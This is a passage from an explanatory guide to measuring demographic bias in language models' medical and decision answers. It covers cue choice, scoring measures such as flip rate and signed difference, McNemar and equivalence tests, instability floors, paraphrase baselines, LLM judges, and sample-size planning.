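The researchers also compared the average answers for Black and White users, separately for each of the nine combinations of model and task. In eight of the nine, the answers clearly favoured Black users with at least one cue and White users with at least one other. The same was true of gender. A tester who used only one cue would have found a different direction from the majority of cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% of the time for gender.

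Two of the three tasks are not medical, but the reversals also appeared in the medical questions for at least two of the three models. Many of the differences were small. Names and earlier conversations usually produced almost no gap between Black and White users, and even the largest effects of dialect, in OLMo-2, changed average outcomes by only 4% to 8%. When the true difference is close to zero, different cues can easily produce differences in opposite directions, and such a reversal matters less than one between two large effects.

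The disagreement seems to arise partly because each cue also changes other features of the prompt. The prompt's reading level, a rough measure based on word and sentence length, helped predict the answer in all nine combinations, and the race that the model guessed helped in seven. OLMo-2 never guessed that a user writing in African American English was Black, yet its answers changed more with dialect than those of either other model. This suggests that dialect can affect answers without the model connecting it to race, although a model's stated guess is an imperfect guide to how it processes a prompt.

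### Can a test change only a patient's race?

Some critics argue that no cue could make a counterfactual pair differ only in the patient's group. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, made this argument about tests for racial discrimination by people. These tests assume that a researcher can change a person's race while keeping everything else about the person the same. Kohler-Hausmann argues that this makes sense only if race consists of its outward signs, such as skin colour or a name. Most scholars say they regard race as a social category created over centuries by practices such as slavery, segregation and immigration law. If so, race also affects what a person's other traits mean, and two people can't be identical in every relevant way except race.

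Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, extend the argument to sex by analogy with religion. Suppose a researcher wants to measure the effect of being Catholic, apart from the effects of going to Mass and believing in the resurrection. Those practices and beliefs are part of what Catholicism is, so it is unclear what would be left to have an effect. They argue that, in the same way, many things researchers treat as effects of sex are part of what being a man or a woman means in a society.

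Suppose a medical record says that a Black patient once left an emergency department before seeing a doctor. Perhaps the staff had dismissed the patient's pain on an earlier visit, as has happened to many Black patients. If a tester changes "Black" to "White", the rest of the sentence stays the same, but a White patient would probably have left for a different reason. The edited record doesn't describe what would have happened to that patient as a White person.

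In a well-known study, researchers sent employers similar résumés under typically Black or typically White names, and the résumés with White names got more replies. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, accepts that such experiments change a signal of race rather than anyone's race, but argues that they can still provide evidence of discrimination, as long as the names differ only in what they convey about race. This argument is compatible with the view that race is a social category.

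Weinberger's condition is hard for tests of language models to meet. The dialect in Tonneau and colleagues' study also changed the reading level, and the prefixes in Purkayastha and colleagues' study sometimes changed the patient's age. A tester can always report what share of answers changed when certain words were replaced. To say that the model discriminates by race, the tester must also argue that the words signalled race and little else, and that the change in the answers was unjustified. Tonneau and colleagues reach a similar view and describe apparent effects of race or gender as responses to particular signals.

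If a model gives worse advice to people who write in African American English, Black patients will bear most of the harm, even if the model is reacting only to the wording and never identifies anyone's race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) note that researchers commonly define the effect of race as the effect of perceived race. A test built on that definition could miss this harm.

The best cue therefore depends on how the model will be used. If a hospital's software inserts each patient's recorded race into the prompt, a test with stated labels measures something that will happen to real patients. People who type their symptoms into a chatbot rarely state their race, so names, writing style and earlier conversations are more relevant cues there. Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several realistic cues and reporting each result separately, along with the range, because an average could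 hide opposite effects.

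## How are answers scored and compared between groups?

In the chest-pain prompt, the tester asks the model for a single number, so the answers given to the woman and the man are easy to compare. If the tester had asked what the patient should do, the model might have written several paragraphs to each, and someone would have to decide whether the advice differed in a way that matters. The kind of answer a tester asks for also limits which differences the test can find.

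### From a single letter to a number

A program can score multiple-choice answers by comparing the chosen letter with the reference answer, but this misses cases where a model picks the right option for a biased reason. Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz (2024), in *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models*, therefore had models explain their answers to questions about published clinical cases, and scored the explanations separately.

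Recording only the model's answer also misses changes in how likely the model was to give it. *Compared to What?* gives the example of a model whose probability of answering "yes" falls from 95% to 85% when the prompt changes. The answer is still "yes", so a tester who sees only the answer finds no difference.

Yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to escalate care (move the patient to more urgent or intensive treatment), are equally easy to score. Researchers often create them by splitting a finer scale. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counted triage levels 1 and 2 as high urgency and levels 3 to 5 as not. A change from level 2 to 3 then counts as a difference, but a change from level 3 to 5 does not.

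Urgency levels have an order, so a score should treat a small error as less serious than a large one. Young and Matthews (2026) compared models' triage levels with nurses' levels in *EQUITRIAGE*, using a measure of agreement in which an error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one. They also counted under-triage, defined as any level less urgent than the nurse's. If the nurse overestimated a patient's urgency, a correct answer from the model would count as under-triage.

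A numerical answer, such as a pain rating from 0 to 10, gives more information than a yes or no. The tester can compare the groups' average scores, but has to decide how large a difference matters. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* set that threshold at one point. Its first experiment ruled out larger differences in pain ratings, but could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in yes-or-no decisions about strong opioids.

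### Five ways to measure a difference

The table defines the common measures for a yes-or-no decision. R = 1 means the model escalates care, and Y = 1 means the reference answer is to escalate. P_M and P_W are proportions among men and women. R_i(M) and R_i(W) are the model's answers for the man and the woman in counterfactual pair i.

| Measure | Formula | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | P_M(R = Y) − P_W(R = Y) | Whether the model is right more often for men or for women |
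| Demographic parity difference | P_M(R = 1) − P_W(R = 1) | Whether it escalates men or women more often |
| Equal opportunity difference | P_M(R = 1 given Y = 1) − P_W(R = 1 given Y = 1) | Whether it escalates more of the men or more of the women who need it |
| Flip rate | Share of pairs in which R_i(M) ≠ R_i(W) | How often changing the patient's sex changes the answer |
| Signed difference | Average of R_i(M) − R_i(W) over all pairs | Which sex the model escalates more often in the same cases, and by how much |

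The flip rate and the signed difference require counterfactual pairs. The other measures work for any two groups of patients.

Demographic parity does not measure whether the answers are right. Zhou and colleagues point out that people over 90 are more likely to die within a year than younger people, so a good model should predict more deaths among them. In their test, one model predicted a low risk of death 8.2 percentage points less often for African American patients than for White patients. Among patients who survived the year, the gap was 3.5 points. The researchers chose patients so that roughly half of each group died, so most of the 8.2 points must have come from patients who died, for whom predicting a high risk was correct.

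Equal opportunity takes the reference answer into account, but it only compares patients who need urgent care. It would miss a model that often escalates healthy men but rarely escalates healthy women. Young and Matthews therefore also calculate an equalized odds gap. They measure the difference in escalation rates between groups, first among patients who need urgent care and then among those who don't, and report the larger difference.

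### A worked example

A tester runs 200 counterfactual pairs and gets these results:

| | Woman escalated | Woman not escalated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man escalated | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Man not escalated | 10 | 110 | 120 |
| Total | 70 | 130 | 200 |

The answer changes in 30 of the 200 pairs, so the flip rate is 15%. The model escalates 40% of the men and 35% of the women, so the signed difference is 5 percentage points. The flips alone give the same figure, because the model escalates only the man in 20 pairs and only the woman in 10, and (20 − 10) / 200 = 5%. In counterfactual pairs, the signed difference always equals the demographic parity difference, because the men and women have the same cases.

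McNemar's test estimates how easily chance could produce a split as uneven as 20 to 10. It ignores the 170 pairs in which both patients got the same answer. If the patient's sex made no difference, each flip would be as likely to favour the man as the woman, like a coin toss. The exact version of the test calculates the probability that 30 tosses would split at least this unevenly:

p = 2 × [C(30, 0) + C(30, 1) + … + C(30, 10)] / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.099

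Here C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 30 flips. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if p is below 0.05, so this one is not significant. But the result does not prove equal treatment, because the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from just below 0 to just above 10 points. With twice as many pairs and the same proportions, p would be about 0.01.

The exact test is also rather cautious, which makes it more likely to miss real differences. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) found that with up to 100 pairs, the test gives a false alarm less than 4% of the time when there is no real difference, instead of the intended 5%. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. In this example it gives 0.071.

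McNemar's test is still valid when the model's answers are partly random, even if the tester runs each prompt only once. Bellibatlu and colleagues explain that random flips are equally likely to go either way if the trait has no effect.

The next table keeps the number of flips at 30 but changes their direction.

| Only the man escalated | Only the woman escalated | Flip rate | Signed difference | Exact p |
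|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 15% | 5 points | 0.099 |
| 15 | 15 | 15% | 0 points | 1 |
| 30 | 0 | 15% | 15 points | below 0.001 |

With 15 flips in each direction, the model escalates 75 men and 75 women, although it changes its answer as often as before. But a signed difference of zero doesn't prove that sex has no effect. The model might escalate chest pain less often in women and abdominal pain less often in men, and a test that pooled both complaints would cancel out the two effects.

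None of these figures measures which answers were right, so the flip rate and the signed difference can stay the same while each group's accuracy changes. Suppose clinicians agree with the model about the 170 pairs without a flip. If the patient needed escalation in all 30 of the other pairs, the model escalated 80 of the 90 men who needed it and 70 of the 90 women, an equal opportunity difference of 11 points. It was right for 95% of men and 90% of women. If the patient needed escalation in none of the 30, the equal opportunity difference is zero, and the model was right for 90% of men and 95% of women.

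Young and Matthews found a similar contrast in real models between how often answers flipped and which sex the flips favored. When they changed the patient's sex and first name, Nemotron-3-Super gave a different triage level in 43.8% of pairs and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 12.0%. Nemotron's flips were almost balanced, with 92 that rated the woman as less urgent for every 100 that rated the man as less urgent. For DeepSeek the ratio was 215 to 100. The net effect was therefore about 2 percentage points against men in Nemotron and more than 4 points against women in DeepSeek. Ranking the two models by flip rate would have wrongly identified Nemotron as more biased against women.

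### Clinicians as raters

Free-text answers are scored by a rater, who may grade their quality or only record what they recommend. Ideally the rater doesn't know the patient's group, because clinicians who rate answers may share the bias the test is meant to detect. A tester can hide the prompt from the rater and delete words such as "she" from the answer, but this can also remove evidence of bias, such as a stereotyped remark.

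In one part of *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases*, Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) did not use this kind of blinding. They showed raters both questions in a counterfactual pair, along with both answers, so that the raters could judge whether the answers differed in a biased way.

The measured rate of bias can also depend on who rates the answers. In the same study, physicians and health equity specialists rated a model's answers to the same 240 questions. The physicians reported bias in 7.8% of their ratings and the equity specialists in 22.0%. But on a larger collection of questions written to provoke bias, the rates were similar, at 14.1% and 12.6%.

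Researchers measure how well raters agree by giving them the same answers. Simple percentages can mislead: two raters who each call 90% of answers safe would agree 82% of the time even if they chose at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the last message in patients' conversations and had models reply. Two independent clinicians, who did not know which model had written each reply, judged whether each of 50 replies handled the missing information appropriately. One approved 52% and the other 70%. Their kappa was 0.47, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

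If the stricter clinician had graded only replies to women and the other only replies to men, the two groups' scores could have differed by 18 points even if the replies were equally good. Each rater should therefore grade both answers in a pair, particularly in studies with only two raters, as tests of decision support usually have.

### Models as raters

Clinicians are expensive, so researchers increasingly use a second model as the judge. This works best for narrow tasks. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used GPT-5.1 for tasks such as extracting diagnoses and recommended next steps from answers. When a clinician checked the results, at least 95% of what the judge identified was correct, and the judge found at least 96% of what it should have.

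Judging the quality of an answer is harder. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) reports agreement between a judging model and medical experts (kappa 0.649) on open-ended exam questions, where the model was given a reference answer. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to spot answers that left out information a patient needed for safety. The AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Even when the model and the clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time.

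The four judges in Afrasyab's study were newer and included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They approved between 66% and 84% of the replies, while the stricter clinician approved 52% and the other approved 70%. The judges also tended to favour replies from their own company's model. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a judge may overlook errors that models in its own family also tend to make.

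A judge whose errors depend on the patient's group or writing style is a greater danger to a comparison than one that is somewhat too lenient with everyone, which may still rank two groups correctly. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, tested how much the choice of judge matters by varying both the answering model and the judging model. They generated 3.2 million prompts from simulated mental health patients of different races, genders and writing styles. Three models gave about 29,000 answers to a subset of these prompts, and four judging models made 684,000 evaluations of those answers. Three of the judges recorded whether each answer recommended managing at home, seeing a clinician, or getting a test or referral.

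The average kappa between these judges was only 0.118. Llama labeled nearly every answer as recommending both managing at home and seeing a clinician, so its labels could show little difference between patients. Llama and OLMo-2 agreed 98% of the time about tests and referrals, but their kappa was zero because both nearly always answered no.

Two judges even gave opposite results for the same answers. When OLMo-2 scored them, the answering model appeared to recommend a visit more often to patients who wrote with little detail than to those who wrote carefully, but when Qwen scored them, it appeared to do so less often. Both differences were statistically significant, so a researcher could have confidently reported either result, depending on which judge they used.

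The abstract suggests that some combinations of models also produced significant differences by gender and race, but the paper reports none for treatment advice. The three judges were small models (7 to 13 billion parameters), and stronger judges may agree more. Afrasyab's four judges had a kappa of 0.65 on a different task. Before judging, Liu and colleagues also discarded answers that were too similar to each other, which probably makes differences between patients look larger than they were across all the answers.

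One recommendation is to use several judges and publish how well they agree. But judges can agree and still be wrong, and *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) argues that researchers should first validate a judge against physicians. To compare groups, researchers would need to validate the judge separately on the answers given to each group, since an average could hide that it grades answers to one group more strictly.

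### Rating one patient or ranking several

A tester can also ask the model to rate patients one at a time or to rank several side by side. In an earlier benchmark on charitable aid, models favoured minority applicants when rating them but penalised some of them when ranking them. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage, and fixed their main test before collecting data.

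The researchers took 12 profiles in each field and gave them names chosen to signal race and gender. Five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated each profile from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked profiles in sets of four. For every field and format, the researchers compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White ones, and women's names with men's. None of the 36 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests, and the reversal did not appear.

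The evidence is stronger for ratings than for rankings. In triage, the average ratings for Black and White names differed by 0.003 points (confidence interval −0.015 to 0.021). But the triage ranking comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.23 positions, more than three times the largest ranking gap in the aid benchmark. Names are also a weak cue for race, and the researchers did not check whether the models connected the two.

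The order of the list affected the rankings about as much as the names did. Profiles listed first gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic difference was 0.049 standard deviations. The estimates are too uncertain to show that order mattered more. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* incorrectly describes the study as finding that the choice between rating and ranking, rather than list order, had an effect similar in size to the demographic effects.

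When four profiles differed only in a name, a hobby or a neighbourhood, the models always gave them equal ranks, which the instructions allowed. Because these rankings were uninformative, Vohra and Ravikiran relied on sets in which the profiles also differed in quality. They rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position.

In a separate check, they reworded the instructions for rating job applicants, and one new wording seemed to lower the ratings of applications with Black names by 0.32 points relative to those with White names. They then found that their schedule had put the Black names on weaker applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points.

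## How can a real difference be told from chance?

Suppose a model rates the woman with the tight chest as level 2 and the man with the same symptoms as level 3. The patient's sex may have changed the rating. Or the model's answers may vary randomly between the two levels, so that either patient could have received either rating. Or the model may be sensitive to any small edit, and would also have changed its answer if the tester had replaced "tight chest" with "chest tightness". One pair of answers can't show which explanation is correct, so the tester has to measure how often answers change for reasons unrelated to the patient.

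### Asking the same question again

The instability floor is how often a model changes its answer when a tester repeats the same prompt. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured it on a system in which the model judges how urgent a patient's case is, orders tests, receives fixed results, decides whether to admit the patient, prescribes drugs and documents the visit. The researchers ran 16 vignettes ten times each without changing a word, and recorded six yes-or-no decisions per run. The ten answers for each decision on a vignette can be compared in 45 pairs.

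The main model, which its interface identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, gave two different answers in 374 of 4,320 pairs, or 8.7%. The rate was 2.2% for moving the patient to intensive care, 14.2% for admitting them to hospital and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. The researchers gave the model no criteria for when to advise caution, so some of the differences on that decision may come from a vague question.

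All ten answers agreed in 75 of the 96 combinations of vignette and decision, so the floor came entirely from the other 21. A test with more borderline patients would therefore have a higher floor, even with the same model.

Across six models, the floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. The two smallest models of known size were at opposite ends of that range, so a tester can't guess a model's floor from its size. Each model ran at its default settings, which may explain part of the spread.

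An earlier pilot by the same researchers shows how a tester could be misled without this measurement. When they changed the patient from a privately insured White man to a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, 6 of 24 decisions changed, but 5 of 24 also changed when they left the description as it was. This comparison was itself flawed, because the model had refused one of the prescribing prompts and the researchers had reissued it with extra wording for the original patient only. They therefore discarded the prescribing results.

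### Can a tester remove the randomness?

Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation between repeated runs, but doesn't always remove it. At that setting, three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer gave the same answers every time, and the fourth model's variation fell from 23.8% to 2.7%. Variation in GPT-OSS-20B, which they ran through a company's servers, fell from 10.0% to 2.4%. These servers process many users' requests together, and the grouping can slightly change how calculations are rounded, which occasionally changes the answer when two options are nearly tied.

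A test at temperature zero can also misrepresent a system that normally runs with randomness. Suppose the model would escalate the woman 49% of the time and the man 51% of the time. At temperature zero it always gives the more likely answer, so it never escalates the woman and always escalates the man. If the probabilities were 60% and 90%, it would escalate both every time, and the test would miss the 30-point difference. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend testing at the settings the deployed system uses.

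Another option is to run each prompt several times and keep the most common answer. With five runs per answer, the main model's floor fell from 8.7% to 5.3%. Voting works poorly when a model's answers are split almost evenly. It also tests a steadier system than patients use, since a patient normally gets only one answer.

### What the floor implies about a flip rate

Bellibatlu and colleagues show why, for a yes-or-no decision, subtracting the floor from the flip rate does not correctly measure the effect of the patient's sex.

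Let p₀ be the probability that the model escalates the woman, and p₁ the probability that it escalates the man. The tester runs each prompt once. The answers differ if the model escalates only the woman or only the man, so

expected flip rate = p₀(1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₀) = p₀ + p₁ − 2p₀p₁

If the tester instead runs the woman's prompt twice, the answers differ with probability 2p₀(1 − p₀), which is her floor. The man's floor is 2p₁(1 − p₁). The average of the two is

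average floor = p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁) = p₀ + p₁ − p₀² − p₁²

Subtracting the average floor from the expected flip rate leaves p₀² + p₁² − 2p₀p₁, which equals (p₁ − p₀)². Therefore

expected flip rate = average floor + (p₁ − p₀)²

Suppose the model escalates the woman with probability 0.3 and the man with probability 0.4. The floor, which is the chance that two runs on the same patient disagree, is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for her and 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 for him, so the average is 0.45. The expected flip rate between the two patients is this average plus the squared difference in their probabilities, or 0.45 + 0.1² = 0.46. The model escalates ten more men than women per hundred of each, but this adds only one percentage point to the flip rate.

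If a tester measured only the man's floor, the flip rate (46%) would be below that floor (48%). A flip rate at or below the floor is therefore not evidence that the model treats the two patients equally.

The signed difference is a much better guide, because it grows in proportion to the effect, while the extra flips grow in proportion to its square. If every case had the probabilities above, a test would need about 19,000 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the extra percentage point of flips, even if the tester knew the floor exactly. A test of the ten-point signed difference would need about 360 pairs. McNemar's test, which tests the signed difference, doesn't require the tester to know the floor.

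### Rewording as a comparison

The floor shows how much answers vary when the prompt stays the same. But changing "woman" to "man" also changes the text, and models can react to any change in wording. The paraphrase baseline measures how often the answer changes when the tester rewords the prompt without changing its meaning.

In *Compared to What?*, researchers took 919 diagnosis questions from a medical exam dataset, leaving out those in which the patient's sex mattered medically. They swapped every gendered word in each question, and separately had GPT-5.2 reword one sentence. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of questions after the gender swap and 14.1% after the rewording. A difference that small could easily arise by chance (p = 0.27).

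The result was different for a version with 70 billion parameters, whose answers changed in 7.4% of questions after the gender swap and 6.0% after rewording (p = 0.04). The larger model's answers changed less often overall, but the gender swap seemed to have a small effect beyond that of rewording.

The rewording has to change about as much text as the edit it is compared with. Llama 3.1 8B's advice about managing at home changed in 6% of cases when the researchers reworded 5% of a message, and in 14% when they reworded 60%. They therefore gave GPT-5.2 up to 50 attempts to write a paraphrase that matched each edit in size. In one message, a gender swap changed a single token (a word or part of a word), so the matching paraphrase changed only "a somewhat intense ache" to "a fairly intense ache".

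Long edits are harder to match with paraphrases that keep the meaning. For the same message, the longest paraphrase turned the patient's question "Should I be worried?!" into whether to be worried "or consider this urgent". This changes the meaning, so a model could reasonably answer differently. Paraphrases like this make the baseline too high, and a real effect of gender may not exceed it.

The baseline can also hide a real difference if the tester compares only how much the answers change. Rewording and a gender swap could flip the same share of answers, even if rewording flips them in both directions and the swap always works against women.

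One of the paper's re-analyses covers non-medical decisions such as loan approvals. Describing a person as Black rather than White raised Llama 3.1 70B's odds of answering yes by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The researchers found that none of the 14 demographic changes they tested had a significantly larger effect than rewording. But in that experiment they compared only the size of the effects, so their result doesn't rule out a consistent shift in the answers in one direction.

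A tester can also express the trait in several ways and check that its effect is stable, a method the paper takes from the literature on causal inference. For the chest-pain case, a tester could write five versions of the prompt, each once with a woman and once with a man, and see whether the answers favour the same sex in all five.

### Measuring changes in probability

Flip rates miss changes such as the fall from 95% to 85% in the probability of "yes" described earlier. If the tester can see the probability that the model gives to each answer, a measure such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) uses more of the information. Let P be the probabilities before an edit, Q the probabilities after it, and M the average of the two. Then

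JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

where Σ adds up the terms for all possible answers. The JSD is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

The fall from 95% to 85% has a JSD of 0.021. If another edit lowers the probability from 55% to 45%, the more likely answer changes, but the JSD is only 0.007. The flip rate counts only the second change, although the first has the larger JSD.

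In simulations for *Compared to What?*, the JSD detected moderate effects reliably, while tests using flip rates rarely exceeded the 5% detection rate expected from false alarms. But the JSD shows how far the probabilities moved, not in which direction. Some companies also don't reveal their models' probabilities, and the measure doesn't suit long written answers.

The researchers used professional biographies to check that their method could find bias where they expected it. They asked two Qwen3 models whether each of 4,472 people was a professor or a nurse, then swapped the gendered words. For the larger model, the swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than rewording did. Few answers flipped because most biographies made the profession obvious. But changing a man's biography into a woman's lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which would reduce a probability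 of 50% to about 38%.

The method can therefore detect a small, consistent bias, at least with thousands of examples. Most medical tests have far fewer.

### The MedPerturb dispute

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) claimed that models react more than human readers do to changes in a patient's gender or writing style. The researchers made four edited versions of each of 100 patient cases, one with the patient's gender swapped, one with it removed, one with hesitant language and one with dramatic language. Four models and 36 medical students decided whether each patient should manage at home, visit a clinician, or receive a test or other resource.

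MedPerturb measured stability by mutual information, which shows how well the answer to the original text predicts the answer to the edited one. The students scored higher than the models on nearly every comparison. But mutual information also depends on how varied the answers are. A model that answers yes to 99 of 100 cases and gives the same answers after the edit scores 0.08 bits. A reader who answers yes to half the cases and changes 10% of the answers, equally in both directions, scores 0.53 bits. The models in MedPerturb almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended a resource, so they could have scored low on those questions even if their answers were stable.

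*Compared to What?* repeated the experiment with matched paraphrases on two Llama 3.1 models. Four edits, three questions, two models and five measures of change gave 120 tests. Only five were significant after correction for the number of tests, and all five involved dramatic language and the smaller model. These five results are different measures of the same two effects, one on advice about managing at home and the other on advice about visiting a clinician. No test showed an effect of gender beyond that of rewording. The paper's re-run of Q-Pain, an older study of pain treatment, raised similar doubts about that study's racial differences.

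When the researchers sampled ten answers to every prompt, 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model exceeded the instability floor, which is the change seen across repeated runs of the original prompt. Only two of the 14, both for dramatic language, also exceeded the paraphrase baseline. The other 12, including two gender swaps in the larger model, would have passed if the instability floor had been the only test.

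These results weaken MedPerturb's claim that the models were reacting to gender, but they don't show that gender has no effect. With 100 cases, a test could easily miss an effect as small as the one in the biographies. Human readers didn't see the paraphrases, so the re-analysis can't show whether models are more sensitive to rewording than people are.

The closest thing to a reply is *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author but doesn't cite the re-analysis. The team repeated the comparison with ten physicians and five models, and again concluded that the models were more sensitive to the edits than the physicians were. To check that the edits hadn't changed the medical facts, they looked separately at cases in which the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. In those cases, the models' accuracy fell by 1.3 to 14.2 percentage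 points after an edit, while the physicians' rose by 0.8. Selecting cases this way partly explains the physicians' stability, but the models' losses are harder to explain by the selection.

These results still don't show that the models responded to gender or tone in particular. On the original cases, DeepSeek-R1 32B was right 82.8% of the time about whether the patient needed a visit. After each of the four edits, its accuracy was between 59% and 62%, although the tone edits covered a different mix of cases. If every edit lowers accuracy by about the same amount, the model may be reacting to rewritten text in general. Matched paraphrases that left gender and tone unchanged could have tested this.

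### Many answers from few cases

Running each prompt many times produces more answers about the same patients. Answers about the same patient tend to agree, so each extra one adds little information about how the model treats patients in general. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' experiment, for example, the main model made 160 admission decisions about only 16 vignettes.

A standard formula converts the total into an equivalent number of independent answers:

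effective number = total answers / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of answers per case, and ρ measures how alike the answers to the same case are, from 0 (no more alike than answers to different cases) to 1 (always identical). The model recommended admission in 64% of runs, and 14.2% of pairs of answers to the same case differed, which implies a ρ of about 0.69. The 160 answers therefore carried about as much information as 160 / (1 + 9 × 0.69) ≈ 22 independent ones.

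Treating pairs from the same vignette as independent makes results look far too precise. If the 4,320 pairs behind the 8.7% floor were independent, its 95% confidence interval would be 7.8% to 9.5%. Bellibatlu and colleagues instead used a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws 16 vignettes at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the floor each time. Their interval is 5.6% to 11.7%, more than three times as wide. An earlier attempt with only four vignettes put the floor at 13.6%.

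Running the model repeatedly on the same case helps a tester estimate how it treats that particular patient, but adding cases usually reveals more about patients in general.

### How many cases a test needs

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. For counterfactual pairs with a flip rate d and a signed difference Δ, the number of pairs needed is roughly

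n = [1.96√d + 0.84√(d − Δ²)]² / Δ²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 to 80% power.

| Signed difference | Pairs needed if 15% flip | Pairs needed if 30% flip |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 120 | 230 |
| 5 points | 470 | 940 |
| 2 points | 2,900 | 5,900 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many pairs. Doubling the flip rate roughly doubles the number of pairs needed, because random flips in both directions obscure the difference. The worked example in the previous section had 200 pairs, a flip rate of 15% and a signed difference of 5 points. If those were the true rates, a test with 200 pairs would find a significant difference less than half the time.

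Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated the effect of sample size, using their main model's answer rates. When they raised the probability of "yes" by ten points in every vignette (or to 100% if it was already above 90%), McNemar's test detected the change 44% of the time with 100 vignettes and 94% of the time with 300. When they raised it in half the vignettes and lowered it in the other half, the test detected a change only 5% of the time, even with 300. If a tester expects a trait to make "yes" more likely for some complaints and less likely for others, each complaint needs its own test, with enough vignettes to support it.

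### Running many comparisons

A tester who compares several groups on several decisions can find some "significant" differences by chance. If there are no real differences, each test at the 5% threshold has a 5% chance of a false positive. Across 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. *Compared to What?* corrected its MedPerturb tests in groups of 12, so a result had to reach p < 0.05/12, or about 0.004. At the ordinary threshold of 0.05, chance would produce about six significant results in 120 tests, so five would not be evidence of a real difference. At the stricter threshold, chance would produce about 0.5 on average, so the effect of dramatic language on the smaller model is probably real.

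With 12 tests, the correction raises the number of pairs needed from the 470 in the table above to about 820. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict, because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results instead of the chance of any false alarm. The tester ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest one that is no greater than its rank times 0.05, divided by the number of tests. That result and all those ranked before it count as significant.

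Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.035 and 0.60. Bonferroni requires each to be below 0.01, so only the first is significant. The corresponding Benjamini–Hochberg limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first four are significant.

Either method works only if the tester counts every comparison, including those that looked uninteresting and were left out of the paper. It is safer to name one or two main comparisons before collecting any answers and to treat the rest as leads for a later test.

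### Combinations of traits

A model might treat White women and Black men almost the same as White men but treat Black women much worse. Suppose it escalates 50% of White men, 47% of White women, 46% of Black men and 35% of Black women. If the effects of race and sex added up, the figure for Black women would be 50 − 3 − 4 = 43%. The actual figure is 8 points lower. This extra gap is called an interaction, and a tester who looked at race and sex only separately would miss it.

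Dividing real patients this way quickly makes the groups too small. Four racial groups, two sexes, three age bands and three types of insurance make 72 combinations, so 1,000 patients would leave an average of about 14 in each, and far fewer in the rare ones. Detecting an interaction also takes about four times as many patients as detecting an overall difference of the same size, even if the groups are equally large. The regression method described earlier, which uses data from all the groups to estimate the result for each one, helps when the groups have enough in common.

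With counterfactual pairs, a tester can write all 72 versions of every case, so no combination is rare. The number of vignettes then limits what the test can detect. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' pilot, advice about controlled drugs changed in three of four vignettes when the patient became a Black woman on Medicaid. Even if all four had changed in the same direction, the exact McNemar p-value would have been 2 × (½)⁴ = 0.125, so no result from four vignettes could have been significant. Race, sex and insurance also changed together, so the comparison couldn't have shown which of them mattered.

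### Showing that two groups are treated alike

A test that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. To show that two groups get nearly the same answers, a tester can run an equivalence test. The tester chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter to patients. If the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between minus the margin and plus the margin, the answers are equivalent by that standard. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% threshold, one against a difference beyond each end of that range.

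The table uses a margin of 3 percentage points and a flip rate of 15%.

| Pairs | Signed difference | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 point | −3.5 to 5.5 | Inconclusive |
| 2,000 | 1 point | −0.4 to 2.4 | Equivalent |
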